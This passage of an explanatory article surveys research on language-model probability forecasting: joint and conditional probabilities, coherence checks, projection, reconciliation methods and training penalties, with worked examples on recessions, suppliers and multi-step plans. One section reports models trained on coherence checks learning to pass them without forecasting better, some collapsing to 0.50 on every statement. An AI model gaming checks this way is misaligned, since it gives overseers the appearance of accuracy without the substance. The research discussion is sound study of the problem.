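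Because outcomes arrive slowly, testers will also want to look at results before all the events are settled. With an ordinary significance test, repeated looks raise the risk of a false alarm. Allen and colleagues recommend *e-values*, which avoid this problem. With nine samples, a calibrated forecast gives each of the ten ranks a probability of 0.1. If earlier results suggest that the top rank has a probability of 0.2, and the next outcome takes that rank, the evidence against calibration is multiplied by 0.2/0.1 = 2. The tester can reject calibration as soon as the running product reaches 20, and the risk of a false alarm is at most 5% however often they look. Each factor must be a fair test given everything known beforehand, so a tester should not multiply in ten results from the same crisis as if they had come one after another.

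### An example from basketball

Sports provide the repeated outcomes that economics lacks. In *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics*, Watts (2026) estimated how likely an NBA basketball player was to reach given numbers of points, rebounds and assists in the same game. The three statistics have a mild positive correlation, partly because a player who spends longer on the court has more chances to record all of them.

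Watts followed 207 players for two seasons each, about 22,000 games, and made three forecasts before each game from the player's earlier games. The first came from a Gaussian copula. The second was the independence baseline, which multiplied the player's past frequencies of reaching the threshold for each of the three statistics. The third was the share of earlier games in which the player had reached all three thresholds, adjusted slightly so that it was never exactly 0 or 1, which could produce an infinite log score.

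Each of the three thresholds was the player's own 25th, 50th or 75th percentile, which gave 27 combinations. The table shows the average log score for forecasts of whether the player reached all three.

| Thresholds for all three statistics | Gaussian copula | Past joint frequency | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.652 |
| 50th percentile | 0.578 | 0.580 | 0.592 |
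| 75th percentile | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.269 |

Ignoring dependence made almost no difference at the low thresholds. At the high ones, the copula scored about 7% better than the independence baseline. The copula's average score was better on all 27 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level on 24. The baseline did worse because it consistently gave joint events too low a probability, as a calibration plot showed.

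The copula did only slightly better than counting how often the events had occurred together in the past. Its average lead over that method was about 0.002 at the highest thresholds, a tenth of its lead over the independence baseline. So nearly all the improvement over that baseline came from accounting for dependence, rather than from the copula itself. The copula's main practical advantage is that it can give probabilities for combinations a player has rarely or never achieved.

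These scores probably understate how much assuming independence worsens a forecast, because Watts scored one yes-or-no question at a time rather than all eight combinations that three thresholds produce. As with the recession, a score for the joint event alone misses errors in how a forecast divides the remaining probability among the other outcomes.

Watts treated each player's games as linked and used a cluster bootstrap that resampled whole players. This accounts for a player's good and bad seasons, but not for changes that affect many players at once, such as faster play across the league. Each player had at least 20 earlier games from which to estimate the dependence. Forecasters of wars, elections or new technologies rarely have such a record and must judge from general knowledge which events are likely to occur together.

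## Do models know which events go together in the real world, and how strongly?

Ben passes every test of coherence even though he wrongly treats recessions and market falls as independent. To find out whether a model makes the same mistake, researchers have to compare its answers with facts about the world. They have used the outcomes of real pairs of events, as well as surveys and data sets large enough to show how often things occur together.

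### ForecastBench's paired questions

Half of the first 1,000 ForecastBench questions from Karger and colleagues asked for the probability of each of the four possible combinations of two events. Questions based on regularly updated data, such as share prices or temperatures, covered eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, so a pair of them required 32 probabilities, four for each date.

Karger and colleagues did not ask their human forecasters about the pairs, because experts' time is expensive. Instead, they multiplied each group's forecasts for the two single events, which is the independence baseline. This should put the humans at a disadvantage wherever events are dependent, but the best group, superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record), still easily beat the models. On single questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.122 for the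 best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a mixture of single questions and pairs, they scored 0.076, compared with 0.130 for the best model, GPT-4o. Karger and colleagues conclude that models are significantly worse at paired questions.

The leaderboards also give the number of forecasts behind each average, so removing the single questions from the combined average gives an approximate score for the pairs alone. The table shows these scores for questions based on regularly updated data. The models had the latest value of each quantity and reasoned in writing.

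| Forecaster | Single questions | Pairs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, assuming independence | 0.118 | 0.082 |
| General public, assuming independence | 0.153 | 0.108 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.162 | 0.149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o | 0.161 | 0.179 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.250 | 0.188 |

Scores should be lower on the pairs, because each combination counts as a separate yes-or-no question and only one of the four can happen. The human scores fell by about 30%. Gemini's and GPT-4 Turbo's fell by less than 10%, and the other two models' scores rose. GPT-4o did only slightly better than a forecaster who gives every combination 25%.

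A failure to allow for dependence cannot explain these results, because the human scores were calculated as if the events were independent. If GPT-4o had multiplied its forecasts for single events, and its score had fallen by 30% as the humans' did, it would have scored about 0.11 on the pairs. The models may have given four probabilities that did not sum to 1, or assumed strong links between unrelated events, but the average scores do not show which.

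### Why random pairs reveal little about dependence

Both questions in a pair came from the same source, but slides from ForecastBench (2025) describe each pair as otherwise "just a pair of standard questions". Some sources still produce dependent pairs. One pair was about temperatures at two French weather stations, and shares in two American companies often rise and fall together. But a pair based on Wikipedia could combine a chess player's rating with a swimming record, and one based on a conflict database could combine protests in Niger with riots in the Philippines.

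When most pairs are nearly independent, knowing which ones are dependent hardly affects the average score. In the recession example, assuming independence adds about 0.017 to the average Brier score per combination. If one pair in ten had dependence that strong and the rest had none, a forecaster who knew about every link would beat Ben by only 0.0017. ForecastBench's two leading models were 0.003 apart on the full set of questions, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

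Selecting only linked pairs would create a different problem, because a model could do well by assuming that every pair is linked. A tester could include both linked and unlinked pairs, and separate errors in the marginal probabilities from errors in the dependence. Summing the rows and columns of a model's four answers gives its marginal probabilities, and multiplying those gives the forecast it would have made if it had treated the events as independent. If the model's actual answers score better than that forecast, the dependence it assumed helped.

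Unsettled questions from prediction markets are also unsuitable for testing whether models know how strongly events are related. Until such a question is settled, ForecastBench scores a forecast by its distance from the crowd's forecast on the same platform. Crowd forecasts for two separate events don't give their joint probability, so scoring a model's forecast for the pair requires assuming how the events depend on each other, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

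ForecastBench no longer appears to use question pairs. The 2025 slides still list 500 pairs in each round, alongside 500 single questions. But *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that by autumn 2025 a round consisted of 500 yes-or-no questions, half from forecasting platforms and half from data sources. It does not mention the pairs or explain the change.

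The progress they report therefore concerns single events. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Part of its success came from copying the market's forecast when the prompt included it, as its answers then had a correlation of 0.994 with that forecast. Copying forecasts for single events would be less useful on linked pairs.

### Knowledge of population statistics

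Population surveys avoid the problem of having only one outcome per event, because they record the same facts about thousands of people. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, May 2025) compared models' answers with ten American data sets on subjects including work, education, health, drug use, household finances, political views and crime. Of its 169 tasks, 75 tested whether a model knew how one characteristic varies with another, such as workers' sex with their occupation. The other 94 used two to five characteristics at once, such as how diabetes varies with age, education and income.

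In the main test, the researchers asked the model a question such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and treated the token probability of "yes" as its estimate of the share of 16-year-olds who had. They compared this with the survey, repeated the comparison for every age, and averaged the errors, giving more weight to larger groups. A score of 100 means the model's errors were no larger than the uncertainty in the survey, and a score of 0 means it did no better than crude guessing, such as giving every answer the same probability.

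The best model averaged 28 on the 75 simpler tasks and 17 on the 94 harder ones. The low scores were partly due to how the models were asked. When Plečko and colleagues asked for the probability directly, the score on the harder tasks rose from 17 to 33 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 13 to 33 for Google's Gemma 3 27B, but fell for the smallest Llama model.

They also scored a baseline that gives every group the true overall rate, such as the same probability of diabetes for people of every age and income. This amounts to assuming independence, since it ignores age and income. The baseline averaged 46 on the harder tasks, and no model beat it. GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini, which they tested on 63 of those tasks, scored above the open models but still below the baseline. *Population Fidelity* similarly found that models rarely beat a survey's overall average.

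The benchmark shows that the models' conditional probabilities are often far from the truth, but it does not show how much of the error comes from misjudging dependence. Plečko and colleagues' conclusion that the models do not know these distributions is too strong, because the baseline has the advantage of starting with the correct overall rate. Suppose 5% of younger people and 25% of older people have a disease, and the two groups are equally large. The baseline gives 15% for both groups and is wrong by 10 percentage points each time. A model that answers 16% and 36% is wrong by 11 points each time and gets a worse score, even though it has the difference between the groups exactly right.

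### Guessing correlation coefficients

A more direct test is to ask a model how strong the relationship is. In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) gave GPT-4o the names of two variables and a description of their data set, and asked for the correlation between them. A correlation ranges from −1, when one variable always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they always rise together. The researchers compared the answers with 2,096 actual correlations, most of them from public data sets on the website Kaggle.

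They used GPT-4o's token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to write each possible number, rather than relying on a single answer. They then spread each number's probability over nearby values, because the original distribution was much too narrow. They chose the amount of spreading to fit 300 other correlations. The result is a *prior*, a distribution that represents GPT-4o's estimate before any data is taken into account.

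The most likely value in that prior had the right sign 78.8% of the time, and its average error was 0.26, compared with 0.51 for a prior that treated all values as equally likely. In the recession example, the true correlation is 0.58, and the correct probability of a market fall given a recession is 0.83. A forecaster who underestimated the correlation by 0.26 would put that probability at 0.64, which is still much closer than the 0.40 given by Ben, who assumes independence.

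GPT-4o almost always got the sign right when the true correlation was at least 0.7 in absolute value, and did worst on weak correlations. Its overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of correlations tested. Gong and Castro Fernandez deliberately sampled weak and strong ones equally, so accuracy would probably be lower on pairs of events that are mostly weakly linked. GPT-4o also tended to underestimate the strength of both positive and negative correlations.

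GPT-4o also estimated its own uncertainty poorly. When asked for a best estimate and a standard deviation, it gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 74% of cases, and its 95% ranges contained the true correlation only 49.1% of the time. The widened prior raised this to 89.2%, but it would have given a 95% range from about −0.5 to 0.9 even if GPT-4o had been certain that a correlation was 0.3. A planner could use such a range to see whether the correlation is more likely to be positive or negative, but not to set a precise joint probability.

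The test included only statistically significant correlations, so it provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o reports links between unrelated things. In a small side experiment, the model gave a correlation of exactly zero for all 50 pairs of variables whose names were random strings. This result is reassuring, but unrelated events with meaningful names are more likely to mislead a model.

### How informative one thing is about another

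Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, tested newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, on a different measure of dependence. *Pointwise mutual information* compares the probability of y given x with the overall probability of y:

log P(y given x) − log P(y)

Pointwise mutual information is zero if x makes no difference to y. For a market fall and a recession, it is log(0.83/0.40), or about 0.73. Averaging it over the four cells of the table, weighted by their probabilities, gives the mutual information described earlier.

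They used three sets of human responses. In the first, people saw a word and wrote the first word that came to mind. After "shove", 94% wrote "push", although "push" made up only 0.05% of responses to all words. In the second, GoEmotions, people chose from 28 emotions to describe online comments. In the third, ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

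A model has difficulty giving a conditional probability when there are thousands of possible responses. If the prompt lists five candidates and asks the model to divide 100% among them, their probabilities come out too high, because the true response may not be on the list. Woodrow and Piech's PromptNCE adds "other" to the list. On the word associations, adding "other" raised the rank correlation between Claude's conditional probabilities and people's from 0.21 to 0.45. It made no difference on ChaosNLI, where the list already contained all three possible answers.

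They then estimated P(y) in a separate prompt and combined the two numbers. The table shows how well different methods ranked 500 pairs from each data set by pointwise mutual information. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Data set | Claude's estimates | Claude's conditional probabilities with true overall frequencies | True overall frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
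| GoEmotions | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| ChaosNLI | 0.78 | about 0.78 | −0.03 |

The last column uses no information about how x and y are related. It does well on the first two data sets because rare responses tend to have high pointwise mutual information whenever they occur. Adding Claude's conditional probabilities improved the ranking only slightly for word associations and seems to have made it worse for emotions, so the high scores on these two data sets are weak evidence that the model knows which things go together. ChaosNLI provides better evidence because the overall frequencies are useless for ranking its pairs.

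Running the same prompt again would not remove most of these errors. In ten runs on 50 word associations, the model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other but only about 0.43 with the human data, so the model was consistently wrong about some associations.

### Remembering a link and working one out

A model may correctly judge how two events are related only because it has read about the relationship. Many articles mention that share prices tend to fall in recessions, for example. Far fewer, if any, discuss whether a drought that restricts shipping through the Panama Canal would make a shortage of a particular medicine in Europe more likely, so a model would have to work this out by combining separate facts about shipping routes, factories and stocks of the medicine.

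Plečko and colleagues found signs that models rely on published figures. The models did best on census data and on arrests, degrees and occupations, three subjects for which government websites publish the relevant tables. Those tables may have been in the models' training data. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 11 of the harder tasks, and still scored zero on all 11 when it could search the web.

Gong and Castro Fernandez tried to separate memory from reasoning. They took 84 pairs of variables for which GPT-4o had correctly given the sign of the relationship, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a new setting for each in which the relationship would plausibly have the opposite sign. An invented example is a town where ice-cream stalls have to close on hot days, so sales fall as the temperature rises. GPT-4o gave the reversed sign for 95.2% of the pairs, so it was not simply repeating memorised correlations.

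This was still easier than predicting a new link between events, because the new settings described the circumstances that reversed each relationship. GPT-4o only had to work out their effect. In the drought example, most of the difficulty is finding the relevant circumstances.

Another of their experiments suggests that less obvious links are harder for models to predict. They took 15 correlations in data about Chicago that experts had marked as worth investigating, mixed them with 100 random ones, and ranked all 115 by how unexpected they were under GPT-4o's prior. The experts had marked eight of the ten most unexpected, including a link between the density of bike-share docks and the wealth of a neighbourhood. The ranking is useful for finding surprising relationships, but a planner relying on GPT-4o's expectations would have misjudged many of the links that interested the experts.

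These studies don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 judge dependence between future events. ForecastBench's paired results come from 2024 models, the newest models in the population benchmark were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and the correlation study used only GPT-4o. Woodrow and Piech tested the more recent GPT-5.2, but on words and labels. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for joint probabilities of real share returns in 2026, but they used the answers to measure coherence.

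## Can models be made coherent without becoming less accurate?

For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that gets a lower total Brier score whatever happens. Making forecasts coherent therefore never has to reduce their overall accuracy, although it can make individual forecasts worse.

Carla forecasts a probability of 0.30 for a recession (R) and 0.35 for a recession together with a market fall (R and M). These forecasts become coherent if she changes both to 0.325. The table shows the sum of her Brier scores for the two forecasts.

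| What happens | Total with 0.30 and 0.35 | Total with 0.325 and 0.325 |
|---|---|---|
| Recession and market fall | 0.91250 | 0.91125 |
| Recession only | 0.61250 | 0.56125 |
| No recession | 0.21250 | 0.21125 |

The total falls in every row, but a separate score can rise. If there is no recession, Carla's score on R alone gets worse, rising from 0.090 to 0.106, while her score on R and M improves by slightly more.

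### Why the nearest coherent forecast scores better

We can draw Carla's two forecasts as a point, with P(R) on the horizontal axis and P(R and M) on the vertical one. The possible outcomes are the points (0, 0) for no recession, (1, 0) for a recession alone and (1, 1) for both events. Coherent forecasts are the points in the triangle with these corners. Carla's point lies just outside the triangle's sloping edge, and the nearest point on that edge is (0.325, 0.325).

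Her total Brier score is the squared distance from her point to the corner for the outcome that occurs. The shortest path to the edge meets it at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the move brings her closer to both ends of the edge. Her squared distance to the third corner, which lies on the far side of the edge, falls by even more.

The argument works for any number of questions, because the coherent forecasts always form a shape without dents or holes. Mathematicians call a move to the nearest point of such a shape a *projection*. It guarantees that

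total score after ≤ total score before − (distance moved)²

Carla moves by 0.025 on each question, so the squared distance is 0.00125, which equals her gain in two of the three outcomes. Dragonevskiy extends a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues to show that the guarantee also holds when a developer enforces only some of the rules of probability. This helps because checking every rule becomes too slow for large sets of events.

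Projection guarantees only a small gain in accuracy unless the forecasts are badly incoherent, and it doesn't identify which forecast was wrong. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a candidate a 0.40 probability of winning by at least one percentage point and a 0.50 probability of winning by at least five. Projection changes both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was right and projection makes it less accurate, but the second improves enough that the total expected error still falls.

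A lower Brier score also does not guarantee more correct answers. Dragonevskiy applied projection to pairs of statements that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, had judged true or false. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that worded the same claim in two ways. For example, a model might give a true claim 0.60 in one wording and 0.30 in the other. Projection changes both to 0.45, which lowers the total Brier score from 0.65 to 0.605 but makes the first answer wrong, because it is now below one half.

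### The ArbitrageForecaster

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tried to use this kind of correction to build a better forecaster. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, writes a related one, such as its negation, and asks an ordinary model both. It then finds the coherent prices that would give a bettor the largest guaranteed profit in the logarithmic market described earlier, and returns the new price for the original question. In the earlier example of 0.50 for an event and 0.60 for its negation, it returns about 0.45 for the event. The bettor's guaranteed profit equals the guaranteed improvement in the total log score, so the method relies on the same kind of theorem as projection.

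The ArbitrageForecaster's answers can still contradict one another, because it adjusts each answer using a different related question. Suppose the model gives a question 0.50, a paraphrase of it 0.60, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.70. The ArbitrageForecaster returns about 0.55 for the original and 0.65 for the first paraphrase, although the two should be equal. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the procedure to its own output up to four times, but the computation required grows quickly with each repetition.

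With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, the method improved coherence on the checks it used. The gain was largest for negations, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for the ExpEvidence check, which is based on the law of total probability. The method did not reliably improve accuracy, or coherence on other checks. These were preliminary runs with three of the ten checks, on a model that is now out of date. The lack of an accuracy gain is compatible with the theorem, which covers the original and related questions together. If a forecaster returns only the answer to the original question, that answer may be the one that got worse.

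### Reconciling forecasts by their reasons

A correction that uses only the probabilities treats well-researched and careless forecasts alike. In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues published a method that also uses the reasons a model gave for each forecast. They applied it to the forecasts from their test of GPT-5.1 with web search, which an earlier section described as incoherent.

For each original question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a *cluster* of related ones. A cluster could contain the question's complement, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events that each imply the next. Clusters averaged about seven questions, including the original. Another language model rejected faulty clusters, and the researchers found no errors in the 150 approved clusters they checked by hand.

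With every probability, GPT-5.1 gave a brief explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties. Finally, a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read all the questions, forecasts and reasons in a cluster and produced a new forecast for each question. Yuan and colleagues trained this reconciling model on ForecastBench questions released between March 2025 and February 2026, and tested it on questions released from May 2026 onwards. The training minimised

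0.33 × Brier score + 0.33 × incoherence + 0.34 × squared distance from the original forecasts

For complements and sets of alternatives, the incoherence term adds up the squared differences between 1 and the sum of the probabilities. For chains, it adds the amount by which an event's probability exceeds that of an event it implies. The Brier term uses only the original questions because many of the generated ones had unknown outcomes. The last term discourages the model from becoming coherent by discarding the information GPT-5.1 had found.

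The Brier score on the original questions fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Squared coherence errors fell by 89% for complements and 90% for sets of alternatives, and violations in chains fell by 83%. The forecasts were still not fully coherent. The squared error of 0.022 for sets of alternatives corresponds to probabilities that miss a sum of 1 by about 0.15, compared with 0.47 before.

Yuan and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones and with versions of it that each lacked one component. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

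| Method | Brier score | Incoherence, complements and alternatives | Incoherence, chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Full method without the written reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Full method without the incoherence term | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
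| Ten runs of one question instead of a cluster | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| GPT-5.1 as the reconciling model, without training | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |

The written reasons account for most of the gain in accuracy. Without them, the trained model improved the Brier score by about as much as projection, which needs no training. Combining numbers alone can be of limited help because pulling two forecasts together can move the better one towards the worse one. GPT-5.1, for example, had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their complements, even though both describe the same events.

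Greater coherence does not seem to have caused the gain in accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues removed the incoherence term, accuracy stayed about the same, but much of the improvement in coherence disappeared. The same happened when the reconciling model saw ten runs of a single question instead of a cluster. The experiment is good evidence that developers can make a model more coherent without making it less accurate, but weak evidence that coherence itself improves accuracy.

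The full method's lead over averaging ten runs was also too small to rule out chance (p = 0.21). Someone who needs only a single forecast could average several runs instead of training a second model. The full method has a clear advantage when the forecasts have to fit together. If a plan requires exact coherence, projecting the reconciled forecasts would make them exactly coherent without raising the cluster's total Brier score.

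The method covers only complements, sets of alternatives and chains of events, not correlations, and someone has to specify the relationships in advance. In principle, it could catch Carla's error using a chain, because "recession and market fall" implies "recession" and so cannot be more probable. It could not catch Ben's error of treating the two events as independent, because his joint probability of 0.12 and the true 0.25 both satisfy that rule. Each cluster is also built around one original question, so the method does not reconcile a question about a recession with a separate one about share prices. Yuan and colleagues propose adding "soft" constraints for events that are related without one implying the other. They also say that cost and running time prevented them from reconciling large numbers of forecasts at once.

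### Training a model to be coherent

These methods correct forecasts after a model has made them. An alternative is to train the model so that its answers to separate prompts agree. Answers already agree almost automatically when one prompt contains all the questions. *Position* (2026) argues for optimising language models for self-consistency in general. For example, a model that predicts where planets will be should also be able to state a simple rule that gives the same predictions.

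Andrews proposes adding the arbitrage profit as a penalty to the model's other training objectives. Because the calculation needs no outcomes or human ratings, a developer can generate as many questions as computing power allows. The penalty also changes smoothly as the model's answers change, which makes it suitable for training.

Andrews lists several experiments in which training improved coherence, though he reports none of his own. For example, Betz and Richardson (2023) found that self-training improved the coherence of models that had learned from synthetic text. Andrews also proposes similar penalties for inconsistent choices, since a model could state coherent probabilities and then make decisions that don't follow from them.

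### Dragonevskiy's experiments

Dragonevskiy tested a penalty of this kind in September 2026. He argues that ordinary training on text produces some incoherence however large the model or its data set. Suppose two authors write equally often, and the first always asserts a claim that the second always denies. Each uses their own favourite style 70% of the time and the other's 30%. A perfect predictor of their text would give the claim a probability of 0.70 after a prompt in the first author's style and 0.30 after a prompt in the second's. Both are correct predictions of the text, because style is evidence of who is writing. But a user's choice of style or language isn't evidence about whether the claim is true, and a bettor could profit from the difference between the two probabilities.

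His training objective, called Arbitr, adds a bettor's profit to the ordinary loss:

loss on the task + λ × guaranteed profit + μ × Brier score on statements of known truth

The task was to answer factual questions. The bets covered a claim and its negation, as well as the same claim in two question formats, one Russian and one English. The weights λ and μ set the strength of the penalties.

The first experiment left out the Brier term. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B four times with different random seeds, and the typical profit on negations fell to 0.003 per unit staked, compared with 0.331 for the same model trained only on the task. But in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on a separate reasoning test fell to chance. He found models that had become coherent without tracking the truth, either by giving every statement a probability of 0.50 or by giving extreme probabilities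 that agreed with one another but were unrelated to the facts.

Adding the Brier term largely solved this. The table shows the average over ten runs.

| | Original model | Trained on the task only | Trained with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from a claim and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from one claim in two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new factual questions | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

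Training on the task alone made the model more accurate and slightly less coherent. Adding the penalties reversed the loss of coherence without reducing accuracy. A test with the Brier term but no bettor reduced the profit on negations to 0.118 and left the profit across formats at 0.137. The bettor therefore produced the whole improvement across formats, while the bettor and the Brier term both contributed to the improvement on negations.

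A similar experiment on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, halved the profit across formats, again without reducing accuracy. Results for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters were less stable. One of four runs ended with 51% accuracy on facts, but accuracy did not collapse in any of four later runs with different penalty weights.

The penalties also improved coherence on transitivity, a rule not used in training. For example, if one mountain is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first must be higher than the third. In the first experiment, the penalties did not improve coherence on conjunctions, which were also left out of training. The average arbitrage profit on conjunctions was 0.070 before training and 0.069 after. A developer who wants coherent joint probabilities may therefore have to train on joint questions. The experiments used small models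 and simple templated statements, so they do not show how the penalties would affect a leading model's forecasts of real events.

### Scientist AI

LawZero, an organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, proposes a more ambitious system called Scientist AI, which would predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a system that considers many theories of the world, weights each by its probability given the data, and averages their predictions.

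Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out what its training objective has to achieve. The target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the distribution that results from starting with a broad prior over possible causal models of the world and conditioning it on all the data. The objective, J, must satisfy

J(posterior) = 0 and J(Q) > 0 for every other predictor Q

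The posterior is a single probability distribution, so a predictor that reached J = 0 would be coherent on every question in its range. Answering 50% to everything would not minimise J unless the data supported 50% for everything, which is unlikely. Unlike a pure arbitrage penalty, this objective therefore requires the model to use the evidence as well as be coherent.

In the design, a second component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might bear on a question, such as "there is a recession" for a forecast of a market fall. The predictor then combines conditional estimates into an answer using the law of total probability. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities among these statements, so a plausible explanation that does not support its conclusion raises the loss.

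The data would also distinguish "this author wrote that the claim is true" from "the claim is true", which addresses the problem in Dragonevskiy's example of the two authors. A different style could still change the probability that a particular author wrote the text without changing the probability that the claim is true.

The proposal has an important gap, because Bengio and colleagues specify the properties J must have but give no formula that a developer could use to train a model. They assume that training will converge on the posterior as computing power increases, and accept that a real predictor will never represent a fully consistent distribution. The posterior can also be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is poor. Some current models may not need this training to pass simpler tests, since the probabilities from the best two in Potash's study were, on average, within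 about two percentage points of being consistent.

### Passing the checks without better forecasts

Any measure may stop being a good one once a developer trains on it. Paleka and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model trained for consistency could learn to do well on the checks without forecasting any better, and the collapsed runs in Dragonevskiy's first experiment are a clear example.

One answer is to make the checks hard to anticipate. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing several checks at random for each question, or having an adversary choose checks the model is likely to do badly on. Andrews suggests having a second model write the questions, with several wordings of each, so that contradictions between paraphrases count against the model being tested.

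Dragonevskiy built a simple adversary of this kind, a small network that divided its stake among eight sets of bets. Four sets exploited real logical relationships, and the other four were decoys. The network had no information about which were real, but it learned to put 75% of its stake on them, up from about 50% at the start. Training against this network made Qwen2.5-1.5B about as coherent as training against the exact calculation had. However, the network chose from a prepared list, which is much easier than finding contradictions in everything a model might say.

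A model could still give coherent answers that are wrong, even if an adversary chose the coherence checks. Training therefore also needs something that ties the answers to actual outcomes, such as the Brier terms that Dragonevskiy and Yuan and colleagues used. Outcomes aren't yet available for events many years away, so a developer would have to train on events already settled and hope that the improvement carries over.

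A model trained only to avoid contradictions could learn to multiply marginal probabilities, as Ben does. Its arbitrage profit would fall to zero, but its joint forecasts would no longer reflect anything it had learned about how recessions affect markets. The experiments by Dragonevskiy and by Yuan and colleagues were not designed to detect this problem. Scoring single events would not prevent it, so training would also have to score the model's joint forecasts against whether both events happened, using enough strongly dependent pairs.

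## What goes wrong in planning and advice when dependence is misjudged?

A planner who treats linked events as independent, as Ben does, can make a bad decision even with the right probability for every single event. Suppose a factory can buy a part from two suppliers, one of which is a backup for the other. Each has a 10% chance of failing next year, and production stops only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a stoppage is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If they have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both suppliers ship through the same port, it is

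0.10 × 0.10 + 0.5 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.055

That is 5.5%, and whenever the main supplier fails, there is a 55% chance that the backup fails too.

The correlation also determines whether the backup is worth paying for. If a stoppage costs $1 million, a factory with only one supplier has an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

| Correlation between failures | Chance that both fail | Expected loss with a backup | Value of the backup |
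|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| 0.24 | 3.2% | $31,600 | $68,400 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | $55,000 | $45,000 |
| 1 | 10% | $100,000 | $0 |

If the backup costs $60,000 a year, it is worth buying when the failures are independent but not when their correlation is 0.5. A planner who accounts for only part of the correlation can still make the wrong choice. In Gong and Castro Fernandez's test, GPT-4o's guesses at correlations in public data sets were off by 0.26 on average. A planner who underestimated the supplier correlation by that much would use 0.24, value the backup at $68,400 a year and pay $15,000 a year more than it is worth. The same planner would spend too little on protection against both suppliers failing, such as a reserve of parts.

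### Plans that need every step to work

Suppose a plan has five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. If they all succeed or fail together, it succeeds 90% of the time. The lowest possible figure is 50%, when no two steps ever fail in the same attempt. If each success raises the next step's chance to 95%, the plan succeeds 0.9 × 0.95⁴, or 73%, of the time. A plan that costs $70,000 and earns $100,000 if it works is worth trying at 73% but not at 59%.

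Correlation between the suppliers made the backup less useful, but correlation between the steps makes this plan more likely to succeed. This is because the factory needs only one supplier to deliver, while the plan needs every step to work. When successes tend to go together, a planner who wrongly assumes independence will be too confident about backups and too pessimistic about plans with many steps. Adding the same safety margin to every forecast would correct the overconfidence about backups but make the pessimism about plans worse.

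The phrase "90% per step" can also mean two things. If it is the chance that each step works given that the earlier ones have, the plan's chance of success is 59%, however strongly the steps depend on one another. If it is each step's overall chance, the 59% figure assumes that the steps are independent. Someone who asks a model about the steps in separate sessions should therefore say in each question that the earlier steps have succeeded, and then multiply the answers.

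### When marginal probabilities are enough

Many decisions don't depend on the joint probability. If each supplier failure costs the factory $20,000 in legal fees, the expected bill is 2 × 0.10 × $20,000 = $4,000, because expected costs add even when the failures are correlated. Marginal probabilities are also enough to choose the more reliable of two suppliers when the factory will use only one, or to set a fair price for insurance against a single event.

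A planner needs a joint probability when the damage from one event depends on whether another happens. The factory could use the marginal probabilities to budget for its average legal fees, but if two bills in one year would bankrupt it, it also needs to know the probability of receiving both.

Joint probabilities also matter when the outcome of one choice can improve the next. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that accurate joint predictions are necessary for a broad class of decision problems, including choosing a combination of options and learning by trial which option works best.

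### The Neural Testbed

Osband and colleagues use two coins to illustrate the value of joint predictions for learning by trial and error. One coin is fair. The other always lands on the same side, which is unknown and equally likely to be heads or tails. The next flip of either coin has a 50% chance of heads, so their marginal probabilities are identical, but their joint probabilities for two flips differ.

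| | Two heads | Heads then tails | Tails then heads | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
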